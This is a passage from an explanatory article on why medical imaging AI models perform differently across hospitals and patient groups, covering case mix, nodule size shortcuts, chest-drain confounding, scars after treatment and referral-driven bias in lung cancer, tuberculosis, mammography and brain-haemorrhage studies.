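| **Overall specificity** | 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% = 94.3% | 0.4 × 97% + 0.6 × 70% = 80.8% |
| **PPV at 5% prevalence** | 45% | 16% |

The same model, with the same accuracy for each kind of patient, now misses 29.5% of diseased patients instead of 12%, and it raises false alarms in 19.2% of patients without the disease instead of 5.7%. A change in the mix of patients can also improve performance. A hospital whose patients are sicker than the developers' will tend to see higher sensitivity, and accuracy rose in at least one prospective test.

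Changing prevalence alone doesn't change the AUC, but changing the case mix can, because the AUC is an average over pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. Suppose the model scores a random patient with early disease above a random healthy person 90% of the time, but above a random patient with a look-alike condition only 65% of the time. For advanced disease, the figures are 99% and 90%. Weighting the four kinds of pair by how often they occur gives an AUC of 0.96 in the training cohort and 0.81 among the referred patients. In a clinic that sees only early disease and look-alike conditions, the same model would have an AUC of 0.65.

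A hospital can do this calculation before it runs any test. At the invented district hospital, 44% of lung cancers were stage I, compared with 20% in the training cohort. With the stage sensitivities above, overall sensitivity would be about 80%, and the model would miss 10 of the 50 cancers rather than 6.

Such a prediction depends on the sensitivity at each stage, which is often estimated from very few patients. If the 60% sensitivity for early disease comes from detecting 12 of 20 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. The predicted sensitivity for a hospital with 70% early disease could then range from 56% to 83%. The calculation also assumes that patients at a given stage are alike at every hospital. Stage I lung cancer includes tumours of 6 mm and of 30 mm, and a hospital that gets prompt referrals from family doctors may see more of the small ones.

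### Lung nodules in three settings

A lung nodule is a small round spot on a chest scan. Screening programmes find nodules in smokers without symptoms. Incidental nodules turn up on scans ordered for a different reason. Some nodules look suspicious enough for a biopsy. *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models for Screening-detected, Incidental, and Biopsied Pulmonary Nodules* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight published models on nine cohorts from these settings, with 115 to 898 patients in each.

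Two of the models, Mayo and Brock, are formulas that combine facts about the patient with a radiologist's description of the nodule. The other six are neural networks, five of which were trained on the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study. The researchers kept a separate group of the trial's patients for testing. They retrained several of the networks to predict the same outcome, a diagnosis of lung cancer within two years, since predicting cancer one year ahead is easier than predicting it six years ahead.

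The AUCs below cover eight of the nine cohorts. They exclude the full screening-trial test group, which had only two more patients than the subset with nodules and gave nearly the same results. A dash means the cohort didn't have suitable data for the model.

| Model | Input | Screening trial, patients with nodules | Vanderbilt screening | Vanderbilt repeat scans | Incidental (range over up to four cohorts) | Biopsied |
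|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayo** | Clinical data | 0.804 | – | – | 0.568–0.864 | 0.621 |
| **Brock** | Clinical data | 0.789 | – | – | 0.662–0.885 | 0.497 |
| **Liao** | One scan | 0.755 | 0.723 | 0.644 | 0.660–0.779 | 0.621 |
| **Sybil** | One scan | 0.879 | 0.779 | 0.763 | 0.606–0.889 | 0.623 |
| **DLSTM** | Several scans | 0.727 | – | 0.711 | 0.743–0.778 | – |
| **TDViT** | Several scans | 0.790 | – | 0.773 | 0.753–0.823 | – |
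| **DeepLungScreening** | Scan and clinical data | 0.776 | 0.810 | – | – | – |
| **DeepLungIPN** | Scan, clinical data and blood test | – | – | – | 0.742–0.936 | – |

No model was best in every group of patients. Sybil led in the screening trial, but models that used several scans or extra clinical data did best on incidental nodules. DeepLungIPN had an advantage on those nodules because its developers had built it from three of the four incidental cohorts. Only its AUC of 0.936 on the fourth, in Pittsburgh, is an external result. On biopsied nodules, all four models that the researchers could test did poorly, and Brock was no better than guessing.

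Sybil's results at Vanderbilt University Medical Center fit a spectrum effect well. Its AUC was 0.779 in screening, 0.763 in patients with repeat scans (both screening and incidental cases), 0.700 for incidental nodules and 0.623 for biopsied ones. Because these groups all came from one hospital, much of what usually differs between hospitals stayed the same. The hospital mattered too, since Sybil's AUC was about 0.10 lower in Vanderbilt's screening programme than in the screening trial. Li, Xu and colleagues note that performance generally varied less between settings at one site than between sites.

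The published confidence intervals make these differences look more certain than they are. Brock's interval for the 364 patients with incidental nodules runs from 0.714 to 0.718, far too narrow for a cohort of that size. It seems to describe the average of the researchers' 1,000 random resamples, not the uncertainty from having only 364 patients. A standard formula gives a margin of about ±0.06 for Sybil's AUC on biopsied nodules and about ±0.11 on Vanderbilt screening, where only 24 patients had cancer. The drop between the two screening groups could therefore be partly chance, but the difference between the screening trial and the biopsied nodules is too large for chance to explain.

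Detection also depends on the type of cancer, and advanced disease may not always be easier to find. Small cell lung cancer grows fast and is often advanced when doctors first see it, yet Sybil's AUC in the screening trial was 0.728 for small cell cancers and 0.899 for the more common types. There were only 18 small cell cases, but the other neural networks showed the same pattern. The models may have had few such cancers to train on. Sensitivity at each stage depends on the model, so developers have to measure it, even where the answer seems obvious.

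### Size as a shortcut

AUCs varied widely across the four incidental cohorts. Sybil's was 0.889 in Pittsburgh but 0.606 in DECAMP, a cohort from 12 clinical centres, and the Mayo formula's fell from 0.864 to 0.568 between the same two groups. One notable difference is that the DECAMP investigators had matched patients with and without cancer on nodule size. Large nodules are more likely to be malignant, so a model can rank patients fairly well by size alone, but matching prevents this. A hospital testing Sybil on just one of these cohorts would have been very happy with the Pittsburgh result but would probably have rejected the model after the DECAMP result. In *Limits in Generalizability Plague Lung Cancer Predictive Models*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, Li says that a single external test set isn't enough.

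Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, isolated the effect of nodule size within one hospital. They applied a neural network trained on the National Lung Screening Trial to 408 nodules of 5–15 mm from routine care in the Netherlands. The median size was 11.4 mm for malignant nodules and 6.4 mm for benign ones. The AUCs of the network (0.89) and the Brock model (0.86) did not differ significantly. When they compared 47 malignant nodules with 47 benign ones of similar size, the network's AUC fell to 0.78 and the Brock model's to 0.58.

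Brock's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with nodule size, compared with 0.52 for the network's, so the network was clearly also using other features. The full-set results could not have shown this difference, because the two performed about equally well there. *Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules Using Time-Series Deep Learning* (2022) makes the related point that tests can overstate accuracy if they include nodules that are easy to dismiss because they are too small to need any action.

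The AUC of 0.89 may itself be slightly too high for referred patients. Dinnessen and colleagues excluded patients with advanced lung scarring and those with diseases that cause benign nodules, such as rheumatoid arthritis. Referred patients include both groups, and a model is most likely to misclassify a benign nodule as malignant in these groups.

Selection for biopsy has an effect similar to matching on size, but stronger. Doctors don't usually biopsy a nodule that looks harmless, and they may send a patient with an obvious cancer straight to surgery. The remaining nodules are those whose appearance didn't show clearly whether they were cancerous, and a model that reads the same scan has little other information to use. In CHEST Pulmonary, Heideman and colleagues also judged the available clinical formulas inadequate for patients referred for biopsy, especially without a PET-CT scan, which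 shows how actively the tissue takes up sugar.

Li, Xu and colleagues hoped that models with more data would do better on biopsied nodules, but they couldn't test this. A follow-up from the same university, *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (Qu, Luna and colleagues, 2025), partly addresses the question. It describes a system that finds the cohort most similar to each patient and uses the model that did best there. On 109 biopsied patients, the system had an AUC of only 0.660, compared with 0.643 for DeepLungScreening and 0.609 for DeepLungIPN. Choosing among existing models therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem for these patients.

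Qu and colleagues also ran DeepLungIPN, which was trained on incidental nodules, on Vanderbilt's screening patients. Its AUC was 0.510, compared with 0.811 for DeepLungScreening. The sample of 257 patients probably included only about seven cancers, so these AUCs are imprecise. Still, they suggest that a model trained on incidental nodules can fail in screening as badly as a screening model can fail on incidental nodules.

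### Sensitivity, specificity and predicted risk

The AUC does not show how a model performs at a particular threshold. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules* (Wulaningsih, Villamaria et al., 2024) pooled external tests from 17 studies with 9,884 nodules.

| | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Screening nodules** | 84% (76–90%) | 84% (78–89%) |
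| **Incidental nodules** | 90% (77–96%) | 70% (55–81%) |

Case mix could produce this pattern. In the cohorts that Li, Xu and colleagues studied, incidental nodules averaged 15 to 19 mm and screening-trial nodules about 8 mm. If larger nodules get higher scores whether or not they are malignant, a fixed threshold will catch more cancers in the incidental group and also flag more benign nodules.

But lower thresholds in the incidental studies would have the same effect. Wulaningsih and colleagues, one of whom works for the nodule software company Optellum, think differences in thresholds are the most likely main reason results varied so much between studies. After they allowed for thresholds, every method still did better on screening nodules. For incidental nodules, the pooled AUC was 0.74 for deep learning, 0.77 for physicians and 0.60 for clinical formulas. Incidental nodules therefore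 seem harder for both physicians and models to judge.

Predicted risks carry over less well than rankings. When Dinnessen and colleagues resampled their benign nodules so that 1.1% of all nodules were malignant, as in routine care, only about 5% of nodules with a predicted risk near 25% were cancers. The lower prevalence alone could explain most of this error. In the network's training data, 7.8% of nodules were malignant. If its probabilities were right for those nodules, correcting the odds for a prevalence of 1.1% lowers a risk of 25% to about 4%. Dinnessen and colleagues' own explanation may well be true too. They suggest that a large nodule in a heavy smoker is often cancer, while one of the same size in an ordinary hospital patient may be an infection.

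The error can also arise when a model moves from ordinary clinics to screening. González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, applied several formulas to people at their first scan in a German screening trial. Three formulas from ordinary clinics ranked nodules well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.89, but strongly overestimated the risk. Formulas from a Canadian screening study, the source of the Brock model, had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94, and most of their predicted risks were close to the truth. However, a formula from a British screening trial had an AUC of only 0.58 despite the similar setting, partly because the two trials defined or recorded some of its inputs differently.

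### Tuberculosis by stage

Lung cancer studies seldom apply the same reference standard to everyone, because a biopsy is risky. Sputum tests are much safer, so tuberculosis researchers can look for early disease in people who seem well. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software* (Macpherson, Kik and colleagues, 2024) studied 483 adults in South Africa who lived with someone who had drug-resistant tuberculosis. Three commercial programs scored each adult's chest X-ray. The team sought three sputum samples from everyone, whatever the X-ray showed, and followed them for a median of 4.6 years.

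| When and how the team found tuberculosis | People | Median score from one program, CAD4TB (0–100) | Human reader judged the X-ray consistent with tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start, from one routine sample** | 7 | 75 | 71% |
| **At the start, only from further tests** | 16 | 57 | 56% |
| **During follow-up** | 38 | 12 | 24% |
| **Never** | 422 | 8 | 12% |

The programs' AUCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.95 for the seven routine cases, but the interval around the lowest value ran from 0.62 to 1. The AUCs for all 23 people who had the disease at the start, 0.87 to 0.91, are more reliable. For the 38 people who received a diagnosis later, the AUCs were only 0.60 to 0.65.

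The results for another program, qXR, give a real example of the weighted average. Its published sensitivities imply that it flagged five of the seven routine cases (71%) but only eight of the 16 that needed further tests (50%), for an overall sensitivity of 57%. A study that took just one sputum sample per person would have missed the harder cases and reported 71%. The other two programs did about equally well on both groups, but with so few patients, none of these differences is certain.

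*Diagnostic accuracy of three computer-aided detection systems for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gelaw, Kik and colleagues, 2023) tested earlier or different versions of the same three programs on migrants bound for the United States. About 70% of those with tuberculosis were smear-negative, meaning that technicians couldn't see the bacteria in their sputum under a microscope, although a laboratory could grow them from it. Such patients usually have fewer bacteria and often less extensive disease. CAD4TB had an AUC of 0.66 for smear-negative cases and 0.82 for smear-positive ones. The other two programs showed a similar trend that was not statistically significant.

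The two studies also show how much specificity depends on the people without the disease. The migrants who had sputum cultures were mostly those with suspicious X-rays, so 85% of the people without tuberculosis in that study had an X-ray that suggested it, many probably because of old, healed disease. In the South African study, 12% of the people without tuberculosis had such an X-ray. At the same nominal threshold of 0.15, the program Lunit had similar sensitivity in both studies (84% among the migrants and 87% in South Africa), but its specificity was 66% among the migrants and 86% in South Africa.

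A single model could produce both specificities. If it gave a correct negative result to 89% of people with unsuspicious X-rays and 61% of those with suspicious ones, the averages weighted by each population's case mix would be almost exactly 66% and 86%. The software versions and the populations also differed, so this doesn't prove that case mix caused the 20-point drop, but it shows that the drop could occur without a worse model.

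### Whether the disease was visible at all

Most of the 38 people later diagnosed with tuberculosis probably had no visible signs of it on their first X-ray, so the software's low AUC for these cases is less serious than if it had missed visible disease. The human reader saw nothing consistent with tuberculosis on 76% of these X-rays, and the median time to diagnosis was two years. The sputum tests at the start had also identified many of the people with early disease, which left fewer visible cases to appear later.

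Some participants may not have been infected when they were X-rayed. Of the 32 later cases that a laboratory confirmed, only 10 involved drug-resistant bacteria, although everyone in the study lived with a person who had a resistant strain. Many of the others probably caught tuberculosis from someone else, possibly after the X-ray, in which case no reader or model could have detected it on the image.

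The reader found suspicious signs twice as often in people who later fell ill as in those who never did. These signs may reflect very early disease. They may also be scars from previous tuberculosis, since 32% of the later cases had had the disease before, compared with 21% of the people without a diagnosis. Macpherson and colleagues found no substantial difference in the programs' accuracy between disease that appeared within a year and disease that appeared after two, which is a little surprising if the programs were detecting early disease.

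Anyone who tests a model has to decide how long after the scan a diagnosis still counts. A short window measures detection of disease that is already present, while a long one also measures prediction and usually lowers sensitivity. The window should follow from the intended-use statement. A model used to choose which scans a radiologist reads today does not need to predict a tumour that starts growing next year, but a model used to set the date of the next screening scan does.

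A radiologist who knows the eventual diagnosis can look back at the original scan and record whether the disease was obvious, visible only in hindsight, or not visible at all. This helps explain misses, but excluding the cases that were not visible changes what the result means. In the German screening trial, 62 people developed lung cancer, and González Maldonado and colleagues could link the cancer to a particular nodule in 54 of them. They left out the other eight, which was reasonable for comparing formulas that score nodules. But if a model flagged 90% of the 54 and none of the eight, its sensitivity for people with lung cancer would be 78%.

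## Patients who have already been treated

Many of the migrants bound for the United States had suspicious chest X-rays without having tuberculosis, often probably because of old, healed disease. Disease and its treatment can leave marks that show on images for the rest of a patient's life, and developers often exclude patients with such marks from training.

Treatment can change a model's accuracy in four ways. Scars and implants can look like disease and cause false alarms. The model may have learned to associate a device, such as a drain, with the disease it is used to treat. Treatment can shrink a tumour or change its appearance, so that the model misses it. Finally, the training labels may not separate active disease from disease that ended years ago. Several of these effects can occur in the same patient, and they can offset each other. For example, a scar may raise the model's score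 while a tumour that has become harder to see lowers it.

### Scars and clips on mammograms

After a breast biopsy, radiologists often leave a small metal or gel marker, called a biopsy clip, so that they can find the site again. Surgery leaves scars that distort the surrounding tissue. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied how well a commercial program, Transpara, performs on mammograms that show these clips or scars. Transpara scores each mammogram from 1 to 98, and its manufacturer classes 43–74 as intermediate and 75 or more as elevated. The researchers analysed 24,427 screening mammograms, each from a different woman, taken at Johns Hopkins between August 2024 and February 2025.

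| | No earlier procedure | Earlier surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| **Cancers** | 164 | 21 | 20 |
| **False positive rate, elevated score** | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| **False positive rate, intermediate or elevated score** | 35.6% | 47.9% | 47.9% |
| **PPV of an elevated score** | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| **Sensitivity, elevated score** | 49.4% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
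| **Sensitivity, intermediate or elevated score** | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

The false positive rate (100% minus the specificity) is the share of women without cancer whom the program flags. At the elevated threshold, it was more than twice as high in both groups with earlier procedures as in women without them. Cancer prevalence was about 8 per 1,000 in all three groups, so it can't explain the lower PPV after earlier procedures. For every woman with cancer and an elevated score, there were about six false alarms among women without earlier procedures, 17 among those who had had surgery and 19 among those with clips.

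The groups also differed in age and breast density. The mean age was 68 for women with earlier surgery, 62 for those with clips and 60 for the rest. About 63% of the women with earlier surgery and 64% of those with clips had dense breasts, which are harder to read, compared with 55% of the rest. For the women with clips, these differences probably explain little of the higher false-alarm rate. These women were only two years older than the rest on average, and even if false alarms occurred only in extremely dense breasts, the larger share of women with such breasts (9.5% against 6.9%) would have raised the rate from 2.7% to just 3.7%.

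Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the program is flagging the biopsied lump rather than the clip. Women have biopsies because something in the breast looked suspicious, and doctors may have left it there if it proved benign. Ambinder and colleagues show one example each of the program marking a metal clip, a gel clip and an old scar, but they didn't establish which image features caused the extra false alarms.

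Sensitivity appeared to be preserved, but the estimates are based on very few cancers. At the lower threshold, the program flagged 19 of 21 cancers after surgery and 18 of 20 in women with clips. The 95% confidence interval for 19 of 21 runs from 71% to 97%, so these data cannot rule out a sensitivity 20 points lower after surgery than in other women.

The usual way of counting also overstates the program's performance, because a cancer counts as detected if the whole examination scores high enough, even if the program marked a scar and missed the tumour. When the researchers counted only cancers that the program had marked, sensitivity was 87% without earlier procedures, 81% after surgery and 80% with clips. These differences could be due to chance, but the researchers suggest that scars and clips may use up the program's marks, which are limited to two per view. Among all the women, radiologists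 missed ten cancers in examinations with an intermediate or elevated score. In seven of these, the program had marked a different part of the breast.

A hospital can predict its own false positive rate from these two rates. In a follow-up clinic where 80% of the women have had surgery, the expected rate at the elevated threshold is 0.8 × 5.9% + 0.2 × 2.7%, or about 5.3%. That means about 53 false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer, compared with 27 in a clinic where nobody has had surgery.

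The prediction assumes that the clinic's patients have had operations similar to those in the Johns Hopkins surgery group, which included women with breast implants, reductions and lifts as well as those treated for cancer. The researchers didn't record radiotherapy. Women who have had a cancer removed at Johns Hopkins get a diagnostic mammogram about a year later and only then return to screening. The 5.9% may therefore be too low for a clinic that scans women in the first months after an operation, when scars are fresh.

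### Brain scans after surgery

Fresh blood looks bright on a CT scan, and so do some materials that surgeons leave in the head. Ridley's *How well can AI software spot intracranial bleeding on head CT?* describes a 2021 study in which Andrew Voter and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran a program from Aidoc on 3,605 consecutive emergency head scans, 349 of which showed a haemorrhage. The program missed 27 haemorrhages and raised 74 false alarms, for a sensitivity of 92.3%, a specificity of 97.7% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 81.3%. Earlier studies had reported higher sensitivity and PPV.

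The program was less accurate in patients who had had neurosurgery, even after Voter's team adjusted for age and for the type and number of haemorrhages. The lower accuracy could reflect more false alarms, more missed haemorrhages or both. About 77% of the false alarms came from harmless bright areas, which fits the first possibility. The team never found out why the program did worse at their hospital than in earlier studies. They urged developers to include postsurgical patients in training, according to Health Imaging's *Algorithm's 'unexpected' weakness raises larger concerns about AI's potential in broader populations*.

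*False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) describes two such false alarms. In one, the software flagged packing material that surgeons had left in place after removing a pituitary tumour through the patient's nose. It also missed what was probably a small amount of blood elsewhere in the brain. A test that checked only whether the software flagged the scan could have counted this case as a success.

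It is less clear how much surgery matters for these programs overall. According to a figure cited by Cardoso and colleagues, up to 24% of false alarms come from postsurgical scans. That would suggest a higher false positive rate in these scans only if they made up less than 24% of all scans. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, 14 of 101 false alarms had miscellaneous causes, including surgical material, while thickening of the membranes around the brain caused 35. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of three programs in routine use, concludes that accuracy held up despite the after-effects of surgery in some scans. But an emergency department may see few patients who have just had an operation, so overall accuracy there is a poor guide to accuracy on a neurosurgical ward.

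### Chest drains as a shortcut

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows clearly on an X-ray. Hospital archives contain many images taken after this treatment. A network trained on them can reduce its error by recognising the tube, which is easier to see than the faint edge of a collapsed lung.

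Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found this problem in a widely used public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). A radiologist reviewed an existing network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in images without a drain. He then recorded which test images showed a drain, and about 80% of the pneumothorax images did.

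The network's AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its PPV was 90% and 60%. The overall AUC of 0.87 gave no hint of the gap. (If the researchers had compared both groups with the same images of patients without a pneumothorax, the overall figure should have been about 0.91, so the comparison groups probably differed somewhat.)

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is receiving treatment, but an emergency department would use the model to find untreated pneumothoraces, which can be fatal. Even if nothing else differed between the hospitals, the department should expect an AUC nearer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

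The gap alone doesn't prove that the network was using the tube, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which may also be easier to see. A later paper, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), gives better evidence. In two public collections of chest X-rays, it found higher scores for images with drains in both men and women, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Pneumothorax size can't explain the higher scores in patients who didn't have one.

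Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. They trained a network to separate normal from abnormal images. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware such as plates and screws, and 0.76 for images of worn joints. Images with hardware are labelled abnormal in this collection, so flagging them was correct. But recognising old repairs doesn't help a hospital that is looking for new fractures, and these easy cases raise the overall AUC.

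### Disease that treatment has changed

Chemotherapy can shrink a tumour without killing all of it, and radiotherapy can surround what is left with scar tissue. The remaining cancer may look quite different from the untreated tumours in the training cohort. Sensitivity probably falls, as it does for small, early tumours, but direct comparisons of treated and untreated disease are hard to find.

A recent study of breast cancer is fairly close to this situation. In *Evaluating the Performance of Mammogram-Based AI Risk Model*, Ogunlade, Dakkak and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial model to 96 women who had already had breast cancer and whose latest screening mammogram radiologists had read as negative or benign. The model estimates the risk of cancer within a year. The researchers selected the women so that a third of them (32) had developed cancer in that time. The AUC was 0.82 (95% confidence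 interval 0.73 to 0.92).

The AUC was 0.79 for cancers that returned in the treated breast and 0.86 for new ones in the other breast. A difference in this direction would be expected if treatment made cancer harder to recognise, but the intervals overlap almost completely, and the model scores each woman as a whole rather than each breast. The study also had no comparison group of women who had never had breast cancer, so it can't show whether earlier treatment lowered accuracy.

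Drug treatment complicates the result further. Of the women who remained free of cancer, 73% had received hormone-blocking drugs, compared with 44% of those whose cancer returned or who developed a new one. These drugs reduce the risk of cancer and can also change how breast tissue looks on a mammogram, so the model may have given lower scores partly because it picked up the effects of the drugs. Treatment would then be a sign that disease is absent, the reverse of the chest drain problem. With only 32 cancers to analyze, Ogunlade and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations.

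Developers can train models on scans of treated patients. *Deep learning in neurosurgery* (Yangi, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a review of neurosurgical models, lists two that measure or outline brain tumours, both developed using MRI scans from before and after surgery. Training on both kinds of scan should help a network recognise the cavity that an operation leaves. It doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on both, so a hospital would still want separate results for scans taken after surgery.

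### Active and healed disease under one label

Tuberculosis often leaves permanent scars in the lungs, and a radiologist may write "tuberculosis" in the report whether the disease is active or healed. Developers who extract labels from these reports can therefore give both the same label. Chest drains, which are used to treat pneumothorax, cause a similar problem. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that public chest X-ray collections contain positive labels on images taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, a model that correctly finds no pneumothorax is marked wrong, and a model trained on the image learns to classify a healthy lung as diseased.

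The clearest figures on previous tuberculosis come from South Africa, where Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) tested 12 commercial programs on the X-rays of 258 people with tuberculosis and 516 without (*Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*). Several programs had significantly lower AUCs in people who had previously had tuberculosis.

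| | Previous tuberculosis | No previous tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.50** | 86.8% | 77.2% |
| **Specificity at a threshold of 0.50** | 37.3% | 87.3% |
| **Threshold needed for 90% sensitivity** | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| **Specificity at that threshold** | 33.0% | 66.2% |

At a threshold of 0.50, the program flagged 63% of people who had only old tuberculosis, compared with 13% of people who had never had it. Sensitivity was higher after previous tuberculosis, probably because scars also raise the scores of people who have fallen ill again. A separate threshold for each group didn't remove the gap in specificity. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, call previous tuberculosis the most consistent cause of excess referrals across the studies they reviewed, including a comparison of programs in seven countries.

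The higher sensitivity is less useful than it looks, because some of these patients were already being treated for the disease and did not need software to detect it. Qin and colleagues counted people who were receiving treatment at the time as having a history of tuberculosis. Of the 258 people with the disease, 91 had a history, and 23 of those 91 were in treatment.

Even a laboratory test can fail to distinguish active from old disease. In this study, a person counted as having tuberculosis if bacteria grew in a culture of their sputum or if a molecular test called Xpert detected bacterial DNA. DNA can remain in the lungs for some time after treatment has killed the bacteria. Of the 258 people, 57 had a negative culture but a positive Xpert result. Some of them may have had only DNA left over from treated disease, although culture also misses some active cases.

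Better labels would help only partly, because old and active tuberculosis look alike. In *PET–CT benchmarked detection and 5-year progression of asymptomatic tuberculosis*, people whose detailed scans suggested inactive disease got higher software scores than people with normal lungs or other damage. Human readers have the same difficulty. Mungai, Ong'angò and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, estimated that health workers with a week's training in reading X-rays had a specificity of 54% for people with previous tuberculosis and 91% for everyone else. The gap was much smaller in *Sensitivity and specificity of tuberculosis screening tools in people with diabetes*, where chest X-rays had a specificity of 88% for people with previous tuberculosis and 97% for those without.

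A Chinese program offers a partial test of separate labels because it scores active tuberculosis and old disease separately. Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Computer-Aided Detection Software in Tuberculosis Case Finding*, ran it on 3,705 outpatients at township health centres. Among people without active disease, it gave a correct negative result to 95% of those with no history of tuberculosis, but to only 44% (16 of 36) of those with one. False positives were therefore still common among people who had had tuberculosis, despite the separate score for old disease.

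The sample is small, however, and the reference standard was a reading of the same X-rays. An expert panel settled disagreements between the program and local radiologists. This process classified 28 of the 64 people with a history as having active disease, a very high share. If some of those 28 had only scars, the program's mistakes on them would have been counted as correct.

An earlier image can settle some of these cases. A shadow that hasn't changed in three years is more likely to be a scar than active disease, but a program that reads one image at a time can't check for change. Chen and colleagues suggest that reviewing earlier images may work better for these patients than raising the threshold, which could miss people who have fallen ill again.

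### Recording treatment and including treated patients

A yes-or-no field for earlier treatment is too coarse to separate these problems. For each patient in a test, investigators need to record:

- the type of treatment (surgery, radiotherapy or drugs) and the part and side of the body
- the date of the last treatment, and whether treatment was still under way on the day of the scan
- any clip, drain, implant or other device visible in the image, whatever its purpose
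- whether the reference standard established that disease was active at the time of the scan
- the date of the most recent earlier image.

Medical records rarely contain all of this. Ambinder and colleagues searched mammography reports for keywords, a quick method that they acknowledge may have put some women in the wrong group. Devices are easier to record because investigators can see them in the images. To test for a shortcut, investigators need patients with and without the disease, and in each group some with the device and some without it. Chest drains make this possible because doctors also use them to remove fluid.

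*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing results by recorded traits can't find a problem in a group that nobody recorded. To search for such groups automatically, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used an algorithm that sorted the pneumothorax images by the features the network had extracted. In the group with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. A radiologist looking at the two groups would probably have noticed the difference. The same method failed on the bone X-rays, where 29% and 26% of the images in the two groups showed metal hardware.

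Investigators sometimes avoid these problems by excluding treated patients, which simplifies the test but makes the result misleading. Before their study of outpatients, Cao and colleagues tried the Chinese program on 277 selected X-rays. Its specificity was 100% on 75 normal images, but fell to 75% when they added 138 images of old tuberculosis, pneumonia and lung nodules. All 54 false alarms came from the added images, of which the program classified only 61% correctly.

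At Johns Hopkins, women with earlier surgery or clips made up 21% of those screened but accounted for 310 of the 824 false positives at the elevated threshold. Without them, the false positive rate would have been 2.7% instead of 3.4%, and the PPV would have been 13.6% instead of 10.6%.

Exclusion can also remove many of the patients who have the disease. In the Kenyan survey that Mungai and colleagues analysed, people with previous tuberculosis treatment were 3.4% of the participants but 81 of the 298 confirmed cases (27%). This is partly because scars on their X-rays made them more likely to have a sputum test. But among those who had the test, 7.3% of previously treated people had tuberculosis, compared with 2.8% of the others.

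Leaving treated patients out of a test is reasonable only if the hospital won't use the model on them either. The hospital then needs a reliable way to identify these patients before the model produces a score, and enough radiologists to read their scans without it.

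## Referral source and missing confirmatory tests

Patients with scars, clips or drains are common in some clinics and rare in others, so the clinic that ordered a scan is a clue to the patient's treatment history. It is also a clue to how common and severe the disease tends to be among the clinic's patients, why the doctor wanted the scan, and how many clinicians have already examined the patient. The doctors who order scans often also decide who gets a biopsy or laboratory test afterwards. When they test mainly the patients who look ill, the model's measured accuracy can be badly wrong even if every test result is right.

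### What each referral step removes

Suppose 10,000 people see a family doctor about a cough, and 20 of them have lung cancer. The doctors send 1,000 for a scan, including 18 of the 20. A chest specialist then picks 100 of these for a more detailed scan, including 16 with cancer. Prevalence rises from 0.2% to 1.8% and then to 16%, which raises a model's PPV. The people left out at each step are mostly those who are easy to recognise as healthy. Those who remain without cancer have something else wrong with them, so specificity tends to fall. The four missed cancers were probably the least obvious ones, so sensitivity looks better at the last step than it would at the first.

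A stool test for inflammatory bowel disease illustrates this filter, because doctors use its result to decide whom to refer. *Test accuracy of faecal calprotectin for inflammatory bowel disease* covers 5,970 tests in UK general practice, of which 52% led to a referral. Specificity was 61.5% overall and lower among the referred patients, because the patients whom doctors did not refer were mostly true negatives. Sensitivity may vary too. A review, *Faecal calprotectin to detect inflammatory bowel disease*, found one comparable study from primary care. Its sensitivity was 72%, compared with 95% in the pooled studies from all settings. Family doctors may see milder disease, or they may refer the obvious cases without testing them. The reviewers also had doubts about that study's reference standard, so part of the gap could be an artefact.

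### One program in three parts of a hospital

In late 2019, a trauma centre in Melbourne ran Aidoc's program for detecting brain haemorrhage on 1,446 head CT scans. Voter's team had tested the same product in Wisconsin. Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*, compared the program's flags with a neuroradiologist's second reading.

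| | Emergency | Inpatient | Outpatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scans** | 884 | 465 | 97 |
| **Scans with a haemorrhage** | 56 (6.3%) | 141 (30.3%) | 13 (13.4%) |
| **Haemorrhages flagged** | 46 | 127 | 7 |
| **False alarms** | 25 | 9 | 6 |
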